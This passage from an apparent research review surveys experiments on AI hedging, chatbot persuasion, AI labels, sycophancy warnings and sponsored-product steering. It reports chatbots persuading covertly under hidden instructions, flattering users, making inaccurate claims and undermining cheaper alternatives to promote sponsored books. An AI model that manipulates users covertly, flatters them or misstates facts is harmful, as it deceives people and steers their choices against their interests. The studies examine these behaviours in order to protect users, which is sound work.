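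People agreed with the AI 80.9% of the time when it never hedged and 74.8% when it sometimes used first-person hedges (p < 0.05). With these hedges, their overall accuracy rose from 63.9% to 72.8% (p < 0.01). Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. The table shows people's accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
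|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person condition, answer without hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person condition, answer with hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal condition, answer without hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal condition, answer with hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

A first-person hedge raised people's accuracy by 8 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3 points when the AI was right. An impersonal hedge raised it by 15 points and lowered it by 12. Hedges reduced overreliance, but on questions the AI got wrong, people who saw them still did worse than people without any AI. Splitting the results by whether the AI was right was an exploratory analysis.

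Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones, but the evidence for that is weak. When they compared hedged and unhedged answers seen by the same people, impersonal hedges reduced agreement by 14 points and first-person hedges by 6. First-person hedges may instead have made people warier of the AI in general. Participants who saw them were less willing to use the system again, and they appear to have resisted even its unhedged wrong answers more often than people whose AI never hedged.

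The yes-or-no questions also made doubt unusually useful, because anyone who rejects a wrong answer is left with the right one. Steyvers and colleagues found less benefit with four-option questions. They simulated a chatbot that matched its wording to its internal confidence by selecting responses in which the two already matched. People then judged the AI's reliability better but did not answer more questions correctly.

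### Whether models hedge in the right places

A hedge can protect users only if it appears on wrong answers. In *Wrong with Confidence*, models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. A user who rejected every hedged answer and accepted the rest would still have accepted about three quarters of the wrong ones. In the medical experiment, first-person hedges reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 8 points. If hedges had the same effect here, hedging a quarter of wrong answers would reduce their overall acceptance by only about 2 points.

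Models also rarely point out missing information. When questions left out a detail needed to answer them, only 5.7% of attempted answers stated an assumption or noted the gap. A user who asks whether "the fund" is a good choice might get an answer about the wrong fund, with no hint that the chatbot was guessing.

Developers may be able to make models' hedges match their confidence more closely. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a 2025 training method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, that did this. Better hedges would still work only if users paid attention to them.

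More detailed displays of uncertainty do not necessarily help. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared markings at several levels of detail. Marking uncertainty for individual tokens (words or parts of words) made people agree with the AI more, without making them better at detecting errors. Marking it for the relations stated in an answer made people follow fewer links and do fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on the markings instead of checking for themselves. The experiment did not compare levels of motivation or load, but people who would rather not check might be especially inclined to use the markings this way.

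### Would a skimming reader take in a hedge?

A hedge such as "I'm not sure" might work on inattentive people because it can act as a cue. They can read it in a moment and understand it without knowing anything about medicine or funds. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, statements of confidence strongly affected people's trust across explanations of different lengths. Like a warning that works as a cue, a hedge might therefore protect inattentive readers more than careful ones.

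But such a hedge would also lower trust in right answers, as the impersonal hedges seem to have done, and it could backfire. Kim and colleagues cite marketing research in which first-person hedges such as "I feel like" were more persuasive than impersonal ones. Some of their participants thought the AI hedged to seem more human or to protect its credibility. A skimming reader could take a hedge as a sign of honesty and trust the rest of the answer more.

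The opposing argument is that people who skim will miss the hedge, or notice it and do nothing. Zhou and colleagues found that people relied heavily on AI answers whether or not the wording marked them as certain. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a study in which 77 people used a chatbot seeded with false information. Those who relied on it too much tended to skip the initial reading of the task and copy whole paragraphs. They also sometimes accepted false information despite hesitating. The study observed people's habits but did not vary their motivation or cognitive load.

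The medical experiment offers only limited reassurance, because Kim and colleagues put the hedge in place of the "Yes" or "No" that opened each answer. A person glancing at the first words would see the hedge and find no one-word answer to copy. A hedge in the fourth sentence of a long reply would be much easier to miss. The researchers also excluded 252 of the 656 people who completed the study, using criteria that included checks on attention and speed. Those checks probably removed many of the people most like inattentive users.

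Some of the benefit also seems to have come from people putting in more effort. When an answer had a first-person hedge, the estimated share of people who said they had searched the internet rose from 23% to 34%. People spent longer on answers with impersonal hedges, 2.23 minutes compared with 1.84. A tired or uninterested person may notice the hedge and trust the answer a little less without searching.

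The experiment did not vary motivation or cognitive load, so it cannot show how much of the effect would remain without that effort. Researchers could test this by giving some participants a second task and varying whether the hedge appears in the first few words or the middle of the reply. If distraction weakened only the hedge in the middle, better placement might be enough, but if it weakened both, the problem would lie in what people do after reading the hedge.

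## Whether AI persuasion depends on an attentive audience

Tired and distracted users may miss a warning, but they may also be harder to persuade. If chatbots change minds mainly by giving reasons and facts, people who do not take those in would be influenced less, so inattentive users might be no worse off overall.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps. People have to receive a message and then accept it:

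chance of persuasion = chance of receiving the message × chance of accepting it once received

Inattentive people are less likely to take in a message. Suppose, using invented numbers, that attentive people take in a chatbot's case 80% of the time and accept it in 20% of those cases, so that it persuades 16% of them. If distracted people take it in only 40% of the time, they are at greater risk only if they accept it in more than 40% of those cases. This reasoning fails if a message can persuade people who have not taken in its content, for example through a peripheral cue.

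### Evidence that facts do the persuading

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues) provides the best evidence for the protective view. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, and rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100. The researchers told each model which side to argue and randomly assigned it one of eight strategies. These included providing facts and evidence, telling stories, and appealing to the person's moral values. A basic prompt just told the model to be as persuasive as it could.

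The prompt to use facts shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. Appeals to moral values did worse than the basic prompt, as did deep canvassing, a technique that relies on sympathetic listening and personal experience. The researchers also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30-point shift in opinion.

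Hackenburg and colleagues randomised the strategies but not the number of claims, so a prompt that produced more claims may also have changed the tone or length of the replies. With only eight strategies, the correlation between the number of claims and persuasion is also very uncertain (r = 0.77, 95% interval 0.09 to 0.99). But other changes that made models more persuasive, such as picking the replies that a second model predicted would be most persuasive, also tended to increase the number of claims, so the correlation is unlikely to be a coincidence.

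Models that made more claims tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt produced about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with averages of under six claims and 16% inaccurate across all conditions.

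Inaccuracy may be a by-product of making many claims rather than a cause of persuasion. Telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

The finding that facts persuade people fits the elaboration likelihood model (ELM), since people who discuss an issue for several minutes are presumably thinking about it and should respond to arguments. But the researchers did not vary how much people thought, so the experiments could not show whether facts are less persuasive to people who think less about the issue.

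### How chatbots argue in everyday conversations

Chatbots also rely on arguments when nobody has told them to persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, starting from questions posted on Reddit, and used another model to label the persuasive techniques in the replies. When the chatbots had no instructions to persuade, 68.9% of their replies contained an appeal to logic, compared with 22.6% of popular human replies to the same posts. People appealed to negative emotions and personal experience more often than the chatbots did. When the researchers told the chatbots to be persuasive, their share of replies with an appeal to logic rose to 77.4%.

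Poungpeth and colleagues conclude that AI persuasion mainly uses the central route, while human persuasion relies more on the peripheral route. But in the elaboration likelihood model, the route depends on how readers process a message, and this audit did not test any readers. Someone could take the phrase "the evidence shows" as a sign of expertise without considering the evidence, which would be peripheral processing.

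The comparison may also exaggerate how much chatbots depend on logic, because long replies have room for more techniques of every kind. Nearly all of the chatbots' replies contained at least one technique, compared with 63.4% of the human replies. Appeals to logic can be fallacious. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), an automated classifier found fallacies in 14.5% of chatbots' messages and 17% of users' messages.

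In conversations about mental health, 53.1% of the chatbots' replies contained encouragement, compared with 19.6% overall, and appeals to logic were much less common. Encouragement takes little effort to absorb, so inattention may protect people less when they seek emotional support than when they ask about politics.

### Passing mentions and open arguments

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. The 3,160 participants, recruited from lists of registered voters in three US states, used a chatbot service that the researchers had built. After four weeks, some participants got a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone. The chatbot was to mention UBI in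 passing, at most once per conversation, and only where it fitted naturally.

The other participants used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks. At the end, some of them had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view of UBI.

| | Hidden arguments over eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in views on UBI (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
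| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly UBI (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Words in sentences naming UBI (median per conversation) | 54 | 212 |

The 1-point shift could easily be chance, and the shift of 0.034 standard deviations was significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.025). People who saw the arguments while asking about something else barely changed their views. But in a separate survey experiment, both of the models behind the service persuaded people about UBI when it was the subject of the conversation.

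Part of the gap arose because many people never encountered the arguments. UBI did not come up for 40% of those with the modified chatbot, even after the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to the service. Assignment to the modified chatbot raised the share of people who saw the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an estimated effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on those who saw it because of their assignment. The open conversation was still about five times as effective.

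The amount of text may not explain the rest of the gap. People for whom UBI came up had about four such conversations on average. Over eight weeks, by a rough count, they saw about as many words in sentences naming UBI as other people saw in one open conversation. The third of participants whose earlier chats gave the most chances to bring up UBI heard more than twice as many arguments as the third whose chats gave the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

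The hidden and open arguments differed in several ways besides how much attention people paid, so this is weaker evidence that inattention protects people than it appears. The open chatbot could develop its case and respond to objections, while the hidden one made a brief remark. The hidden chatbot also often conceded UBI's benefits before arguing against it. The researchers measured opinions immediately after the open conversation but sometimes weeks after a hidden argument.

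Some of the hidden arguments' influence may therefore have faded. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening to raise UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect of hearing the argument was 0.14 standard deviations, about twice the overall figure. Velez and colleagues caution against treating this comparison as causal, because people's own behaviour determined who had a recent opening.

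Participants rated the open chatbot as far more intent on persuading them than a neutral chat, yet they still changed their views, so it did not succeed by catching them off guard. The experiment shows that brief remarks persuade people much less than a sustained argument does, but it does not show how a distracted person would respond to the sustained argument.

The result is most reassuring about companies that might secretly promote a political cause, because political subjects seldom come up. Abortion, for example, featured in only 0.04% of conversations on the service. Someone who asks whether to move their savings has less protection, because they raised the subject themselves and want a recommendation. They can also act on the recommendation without taking in the reasons, much as Shaw and Nave's participants could copy a puzzle answer without following the explanation.

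### Long lists of facts as a cue

Facts can also persuade people who notice only how many there are. When Hackenburg and colleagues told GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and a reader might be impressed by the number without considering any of the claims. If so, inattention would offer little protection and might even make readers easier to persuade.

The decline in accuracy does not show which explanation is right. Models could become more persuasive while becoming less accurate if readers responded to the number of claims without judging them, or if readers considered every claim carefully but had no way to check it. Participants also said they had learned more from conversations with more claims. This suggests they absorbed some of the content, although people can feel well informed after skimming a long list.

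*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* offers some experimental support for the cue explanation. A person or OpenAI's reasoning model o3 tried to persuade someone to choose a particular policy from three options by revealing facts about the options. The researchers also programmed a "rational" target that changed its choice only when new facts made another policy suit its values better.

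When people chose according to their own values, o3 succeeded in 66% of its games, though the facts it revealed would have persuaded the programmed target in only 12%. It revealed about five facts per game, roughly twice as many as human persuaders did, and the researchers suggest that the sheer number of facts may have persuaded people.

Other explanations are possible, because o3 also tried to change what people valued. In one game it argued that tight safety controls often hide problems, which someone might accept after careful thought. The researchers also had to infer people's values from a short survey, and o3 played only 41 of the games in this experiment.

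People can differ from the programmed target without choosing carelessly. In an earlier experiment, in which researchers assigned people the values they played with, the programmed target would never have made a better choice than the person did, and would have made a worse one in 19% of games.

### Whether conversation adds to persuasion

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tried to get people to think more about a message (elaboration) by having them interact with a chatbot instead of only reading what it wrote. They ran two experiments with GPT-4 and 3,681 Americans in total, one on immigration and one on schools. Some participants read a single generic message against their view, and others read one tailored to their background and beliefs. A third group had a six-turn exchange in which the model argued with them. A fourth had a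 "motivational interview", in which the model offered no new arguments and encouraged them to find their own reasons to change.

The generic message did about as well as the tailored message and the argument, and the motivational interview often did worst. The researchers had expected the two kinds of conversation, the argument and the interview, to persuade people most. Most treatments shifted attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of about 2 points between treatments, so any benefit from interaction was probably small.

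Argyle and colleagues say that theories such as the ELM may need to be revised or replaced, but they urge caution. The results count against the idea that more thought means more persuasion, but the ELM predicts this only for strong arguments. If GPT-4's arguments were middling, extra thought could leave the average effect unchanged. In the formula used earlier, elaboration makes no difference when argument quality (Q) equals cue strength (C).

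To test the ELM's prediction, the researchers would have had to vary argument quality, which they deliberately kept similar across treatments. Chatting may also be a poor way to increase elaboration, since people can reply to a chatbot without thinking hard about what it said. The motivational interview's weak results are consistent with the view that facts are what persuade people, because the interview asked people to supply their own reasons and gave them no new information.

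Hackenburg and colleagues did find that conversation shifted opinions more than a 200-word message, by 2.9 points with GPT-4o and 3.6 points with GPT-4.5. Their conversations lasted nine minutes on average, while the treatments in Argyle and colleagues' experiments took a few minutes at most. A longer conversation might persuade people by making them think more, but it also gives the chatbot time to present more facts.

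A single 200-word message from GPT-4o shifted opinions by 6.1 points, about two thirds as much as a conversation did. An inattentive user who would never sit through a political discussion might therefore still be influenced by one answer, if they read it.

### Who changes their mind, and for how long

If AI persuades through sound arguments, people who enjoy thinking (those with a high "need for cognition") should be at least as easy to persuade as others. Carrillo and colleagues followed 770 Italians through four weekly chats with AI about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. Participants with a higher need for cognition reported that the chats had changed their opinions more, as did those who trusted AI more. Still, most participants stayed about as convinced of their original position from week to week.

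By contrast, people low in need for cognition were easier to persuade in the experiments where an AI advisor argued for right or wrong answers. The ELM fits both results if the arguments in the Italian chats were better than the advisor's. But Carrillo and colleagues did not vary argument quality, so their study cannot confirm this explanation.

The link with trust fits the ELM less well. Under the ELM, people who exchange ten messages with a chatbot should rely less on their impression of the source than people who barely engage with it. But trust could still have an effect, because careful thinkers can treat a source's reliability as evidence.

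The study relied on people's own reports of how much their opinions had changed, and those who enjoy thinking may be more willing to say that a discussion influenced them. Its title is too strong in saying that AI can persuade "only" psychologically susceptible people. In one of its statistical models, people's traits, the topic, the chatbot and features of the conversation together explained about 17% of the variation in reported opinion change.

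The study also provides little evidence about inattentive people. Participants had to write at least 50 words about their position before the chatbot replied, and the website suggested responses that challenged the chatbot's claims. Of the 2,545 people the researchers invited, 814 completed all four chats, and the least interested probably dropped out or never started.

How long the effects last could also indicate how people processed the messages, since the ELM predicts that attitudes based on arguments fade more slowly. Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations designed to weaken people's views reduced their confidence in those views for up to 21 days.

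Lasting effects like these are consistent with persuasion through the central route but do not establish it, because most of the change that a likable speaker produced in Chaiken's first experiment also lasted ten days.

### Participants who are paid to pay attention

Most of these results come from people who had agreed to read a message or hold a conversation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) observe in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research on AI persuasion examines attitude change under "enforced exposure". Even participants in the UBI field experiment were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, although they could choose the subjects.

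Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study could have left after two turns and still been paid, but they stayed for seven on average. This suggests they were interested, or at least willing to keep going. The researchers say it is unclear whether people would sustain such demanding discussions outside a survey, given limited interest in politics and competing demands on their attention. Argyle and colleagues chose their survey company partly because its respondents were attentive, and they warn that effects might shrink when people have more distractions.

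Both warnings concern the average effect of AI persuasion in everyday life, which could shrink even if inattentive people were easy to persuade, because many might never start a conversation. Among those who started one but skimmed the replies, the effect could be smaller or larger than among careful readers.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no significant overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans (0.02 standard deviations, p = 0.53), though results varied widely between studies. This does not settle whether AI persuasion depends on an attentive audience, because AI and people could be equally persuasive in different ways, with one relying on facts and the other on emotion.

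Hölbling and colleagues examined whether the results depended on the model, the topic and whether people could reply, but they did not record how attentive or motivated the participants were. All seven studies recruited people through online services such as Prolific, which pay them to take part. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and most comparisons involved versions of GPT-3 or GPT-4.

Newer models may be more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven of them on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. These were also survey experiments, so they are better evidence of how AI can persuade attentive people than of its effect on people who skim.

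### An experiment on attention and facts

None of these experiments varied how much attention people paid to the AI's message. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* calls for experiments on processing routes in which models such as o3 compete with human persuaders. The researchers expect that humans may do better with reflective people, because humans are better at finding out what someone knows and wants. Those experiments would show whether humans or models are better at persuading attentive people, but not whether a long list of facts works as a set of arguments or as a cue.

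Researchers could test this by having a chatbot make either five or 20 claims, all relevant or all irrelevant, to participants who are either undisturbed or doing a second task. If people weigh the claims as arguments, adding relevant ones should persuade distracted participants less than attentive ones. Adding irrelevant claims should persuade distracted participants more if people respond to the number of claims rather than their content. Comparing the average change in opinion between distracted and attentive participants would show whether distraction protects people from persuasion overall.

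Such an experiment would have to be large. At 0.30 points per claim, 15 extra claims would add about 4.5 points of persuasion. Suppose that distraction halved that effect and that people's answers had a standard deviation of 20 points, which is only a guess. Researchers would then need about 10,000 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if they varied only distraction and the number of claims. This is feasible, since Hackenburg and colleagues recruited more than seven times as many.

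## Labels and warnings

A label can fail because people overlook it or because reading it makes no difference to them. A more prominent label might help people who overlook it. But if reading the label makes no difference, it doesn't protect even attentive users, so tired or distracted users are little worse off. Most experiments on AI labels have made the label hard to miss, so they are better evidence about people who read labels than about people who don't.

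### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested an AI label in the week before the EU began requiring chatbot providers to tell users they are dealing with an AI. 1,500 UK adults gave their opinion on one of 60 policies before and after talking with a chatbot that argued for it. The chatbot used the fact-heavy prompt that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues.

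A third of the participants saw no label. Another third saw a page stating that their conversation partner was an AI, then a banner repeating this throughout the chat. The rest saw the same AI label along with a disclosure of what the chatbot was trying to do. People who saw either page had to stay on it for at least 10 seconds.

| | No label | AI label | AI label and disclosed intent |
|---|---|---|---|
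| Shift towards the chatbot's position (points out of 100) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Recalled the label or disclosure | – | 97.8% | 79.1% |
| Openly disagreed with the chatbot | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

The AI label did not reduce persuasion. After adjusting for people's initial opinions, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated its effect at 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −2.0 to 2.1.

Inattention cannot explain this result, because 97.8% of the people shown the label remembered seeing it. Of those shown no label, 29.5% also said they had seen one, but even if everyone who missed the label guessed at that rate, about 97% must have noticed it.

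A better explanation is that the label gave people information they already had. Even without it, 98% of participants knew they had been talking to an AI. The result is therefore weak evidence about situations in which people might mistake an AI for a person.

Written messages give fewer clues about their author. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had 1,601 Americans read a GPT-4o message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it and others that a human policy expert had. The rest were told nothing about the author, and only 31% of them thought an AI had written the message.

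The AI label therefore gave many readers new information, and 94.6% of those who saw it believed it. But it made no clear difference to how much the messages shifted opinions. The average shift was 9.7 points, and the estimated difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0). Opinion shifts also did not differ significantly between the AI label and the human label.

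The word "expert" may have made the label more reassuring than an ordinary AI label. The researchers had also corrected factual errors in the messages, so readers who judged the messages by their content had no obvious reason to change their minds because of the author.

Both experiments excluded people who failed attention checks, and neither tested whether an AI label affects inattentive readers more than attentive ones. It might if inattentive readers rely more on the source of a message, as the ELM predicts, and if they notice the label and see AI as a less credible source.

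### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

Disclosing the chatbot's purpose worked much better. In the third group of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the opening page stated that the chatbot had instructions to change the person's opinion and not to admit that it was trying to persuade. The page also named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted the instructions. During the conversation, a banner repeated that "this AI chatbot is instructed to change your opinion".

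This disclosure reduced the shift in opinion by 6.8 points compared with the AI label alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). Both groups saw the AI label, so the additional information must have caused the reduction. The reduction was similar for policies on which people had been easier or harder to persuade in earlier research.

People who saw the disclosure reported arguing against the chatbot in their heads more than people who saw no label, and twice as many openly disagreed with it. They also wrote slightly more messages, 3.4 compared with 3.0, so they were not simply ending the conversation sooner. The disclosure may therefore have encouraged them to examine the arguments, which a forewarning can do according to the ELM. If so, it should help distracted people less, because finding flaws takes effort.

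But people who saw the disclosure also felt about 5 points colder towards the chatbot on a 100-point scale. A vague dislike takes little effort, so it could protect a distracted person too. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured these reactions only after people had given their final opinions, so the data cannot show whether counterarguing or dislike produced the resistance.

The experiment also tested the disclosure only as a whole. An inattentive user could take in the short statement about changing opinions at a glance but would probably skip the much longer quoted instructions. If most of the effect came from the instructions, a brief banner would protect people less than these results suggest.

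The disclosure halved persuasion, but it may not have improved people's judgment. The experiment did not compare sound arguments with misleading ones, so the disclosure may have made people resist both. A health service that used a chatbot to explain a vaccine's benefits could also lose influence. The disclosure also depends on the operator being honest about the chatbot's purpose, and a company that wants to mislead people has a reason to lie about that.

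### Warning people about flattery

A warning can describe a flaw in a chatbot's behaviour instead of its purpose. One such flaw is sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified.

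Some participants saw no banner, and others saw one stating only that the chatbot was an AI. A third group's banner warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a fourth group's added that this had been shown to harm relationships and well-being. The banners stayed above the chat for all eight turns.

The plain AI banner had no detectable effect. Both warnings about flattery made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. These effects were small, between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. Neither warning significantly reduced people's belief that they had been in the right or increased their willingness to repair the relationship.

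Inattention cannot easily explain why the warning banners lowered trust but did not change people's view of their conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues report no test of whether people remembered the banners, but some people must have read them for trust to fall. If many others overlooked them, the average effects on both trust and people's view of their conflict would have been weaker.

The contrast may be weaker than the title suggests. The two warnings reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations. Neither reduction was statistically significant, but they were not much smaller than some of the effects on trust. Their confidence intervals include reductions as large as 0.19 and 0.20, so the experiment did not rule out a reduction of 0.15, the smallest effect the researchers had said they cared about.

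The results for repairing the relationship are clearer, at least for the more severe warning. Its estimated effect was −0.01 standard deviations, and the confidence interval excluded improvements above 0.09.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, which the banners did not change. They also suggest that people may accept a general warning without applying it to themselves. Someone who reads that a chatbot can agree with people who are wrong still has to consider whether they are wrong this time. The disclosure of persuasive intent named the exact position the chatbot would promote, so people had less to work out. This may be partly why it worked better, although the two experiments also differed in their chatbots, topics and outcomes.

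If general warnings do little for attentive people, making the warnings easier to notice is unlikely to help inattentive people much. The savings example's banner about mistakes is even more general than these warnings.

### "Sponsored" labels in a shopping chat

Labels can be more specific for commercial persuasion, because they can mark the product that someone is paying to promote. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of more than 5,000. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books participants saw as sponsored, but most participants did not know this.

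Some participants used an ordinary search engine that listed sponsored books first. Others used a chatbot that either listed sponsored books first or actively promoted them. In one version, the researchers warned people that the chatbot would promote some books and labeled each of those books "Sponsored". In another, they instructed the chatbot to hide what it was doing.

| | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
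|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot promoting sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot promoting them, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot promoting them covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Without a disclosure, few people noticed that the chatbot was steering them toward certain books. Only 22.3% reported any bias when it promoted the books openly, and 14.6% when it did so covertly. Those who noticed could usually identify which books it was promoting.

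The share of people who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the labels and warning, but the difference was not statistically significant. This result is only weak evidence that labels have no effect. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about 1 point, before any correction for the number of comparisons. The researchers designed the study to detect differences of around 10 points. They also tested the labels about three weeks after the unlabelled chatbot, in a separate round of data collection, so random assignment did not make those two groups comparable.

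Even if the labels had reduced the share of people choosing sponsored books by 12 points, far more people would still have chosen those books than when the chatbot only listed them first.

When "Sponsored" labels appeared next to the books, the average detection score was only 35.1%, but inattention may not be the reason. The score is the share of the books a person named as favoured that were actually sponsored, with zero for anyone who reported no bias. Someone could therefore see a label, not consider the chatbot biased, and score zero. Salvi and colleagues suspect that many people registered the labels but didn't take them into account when judging the chatbot's recommendations. They did not report testing whether people remembered the labels, so the study cannot distinguish people who overlooked them from people who read and disregarded them.

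People may not have fully understood what the labels meant. Participants could keep their book or take $1, and could reconsider after the researchers explained the experiment. The share who kept the book then fell by 5 percentage points among people who had seen labels throughout, about the same as among people who had not. If the labels had already made the chatbot's influence clear, the explanation should have changed fewer minds among the people who saw them.

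The labels also marked only part of what the chatbot was doing. Its success was most closely associated with adding caveats to books that were not sponsored, followed by describing those books flatly. A label on the promoted book does not reveal either tactic. In the savings example, a "Sponsored" label next to the fund would not reveal that the chatbot had been unfair to a cheaper one. Chatbots sometimes even presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

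Ignoring the label was not necessarily a mistake in this study. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so these books were no worse on average than the others, and participants did not pay for them. People might take a label more seriously if the wrong choice could cost them money.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), a test of pop-up alerts about manipulation, cites the shopping study and a similar one as evidence that recognising manipulation and resisting it may be separate problems. In the second study, people who recognised that an assistant was steering them still often chose the product it promoted.

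### Warnings that interrupt another task

Research on computer security provides more direct evidence of how distraction affects people's responses to warnings. In *More Harm Than Good?*, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016) taught 24 people which browser extension permissions were malicious, and tested them until they classified every one correctly. The participants then accepted or rejected a series of permission requests while lying in a brain scanner.

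Participants responded wrongly to 7.4% of the requests when they had nothing else to do, and to 22.9% when they had to keep a seven-digit code in mind at the same time. When the request appeared just after they had finished with the code, they responded wrongly to 8.8%.

The participants almost certainly saw the requests, which replaced the code on the screen and required an answer. They more likely had trouble using what they had learned, as Albarracin and Wyer's distracted readers seemed not to use claims they had understood. The scans support this interpretation, because holding the code in mind reduced activity in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in retrieving memories. People whose activity fell more also tended to show a larger increase in errors, but a correlation among 24 people is imprecise.

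Jenkins and colleagues then tested a real warning in a more natural setting. They recruited 856 people online to watch a short video, describe it and copy a confirmation code to another page. The warning was a message from Google's Chrome browser offering to remove unwanted software, and the researchers varied when it appeared.

| When the message appeared | Ignored it |
|---|---|
| While waiting for a page to load | 22.1% |
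| While waiting for the site to process the video | 24.5% |
| After the video | 43.8% |
| When the first page loaded | 44.8% |
| When moving to another website | 46.3% |
| While moving to close the window | 74.5% |
| While typing | 77.9% |
| During the video | 79.4% |
| While copying the code | 87.2% |

Nearly four in five people ignored the message when they were busy watching the video, but fewer than half ignored the same message just after it. Better timing might therefore help more than clearer wording.

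But "ignored" here means that a person clicked neither of the message's two buttons. Jenkins and colleagues counted people who dismissed the message as having responded, because some people in a pilot test had dismissed it when they suspected that it was itself malicious. The figures therefore measure how many people reacted to the warning, whether or not they followed it. People did move the mouse more slowly and less directly when the message came at a quiet moment, which suggests that they gave it more thought.

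In exploratory research by Williams, people were more likely to accept fraudulent computer messages that interrupted a demanding memory task than ones that appeared afterwards. The size of this difference depended on the content of the message. A busy person may therefore overlook a genuine warning and still agree to a request that they would normally question.

Compared with these experiments, the conditions of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's test look unusually favourable. Their disclosure first appeared on its own page before the conversation started, and participants had nothing else to read for 10 seconds. Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2022) note that earlier research on frightening security messages had overlooked whether the message was the user's main task or an interruption. Experiments on AI labels have not varied whether the label interrupts another task either.

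Chatbots could show a disclosure before the first answer or while the user waits for a reply, instead of leaving it at the edge of the screen. That should help people who are distracted by the conversation itself. It would help less for someone half watching television, who may be just as distracted during the wait.

### Warnings people have seen before

Most experiments test AI labels in a single session, but regular users may see the same banner every day. Their response to it may fade with repetition, which psychologists call habituation, and this can add to the effects of tiredness and distraction.

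Habituation to warnings can begin almost at once. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a security warning, and fell further after that. For *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues used a brain scanner and eye tracking to follow 15 people over five days, showing them 40 warnings four times a day.

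On the first day, people's eyes stopped at an average of 9.1 points on each warning. By the fifth day, the average had fallen to 7.4. Each warning appeared for three seconds, and the time people spent looking at it fell less, from 2.3 seconds to 2.1. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to prevent a decline over the week.

This decline is modest given that participants had seen each warning 20 times. But they had to rate how serious every warning was, which gave them a reason to keep looking. Chatbot users have no such task and can stop reading the banner.

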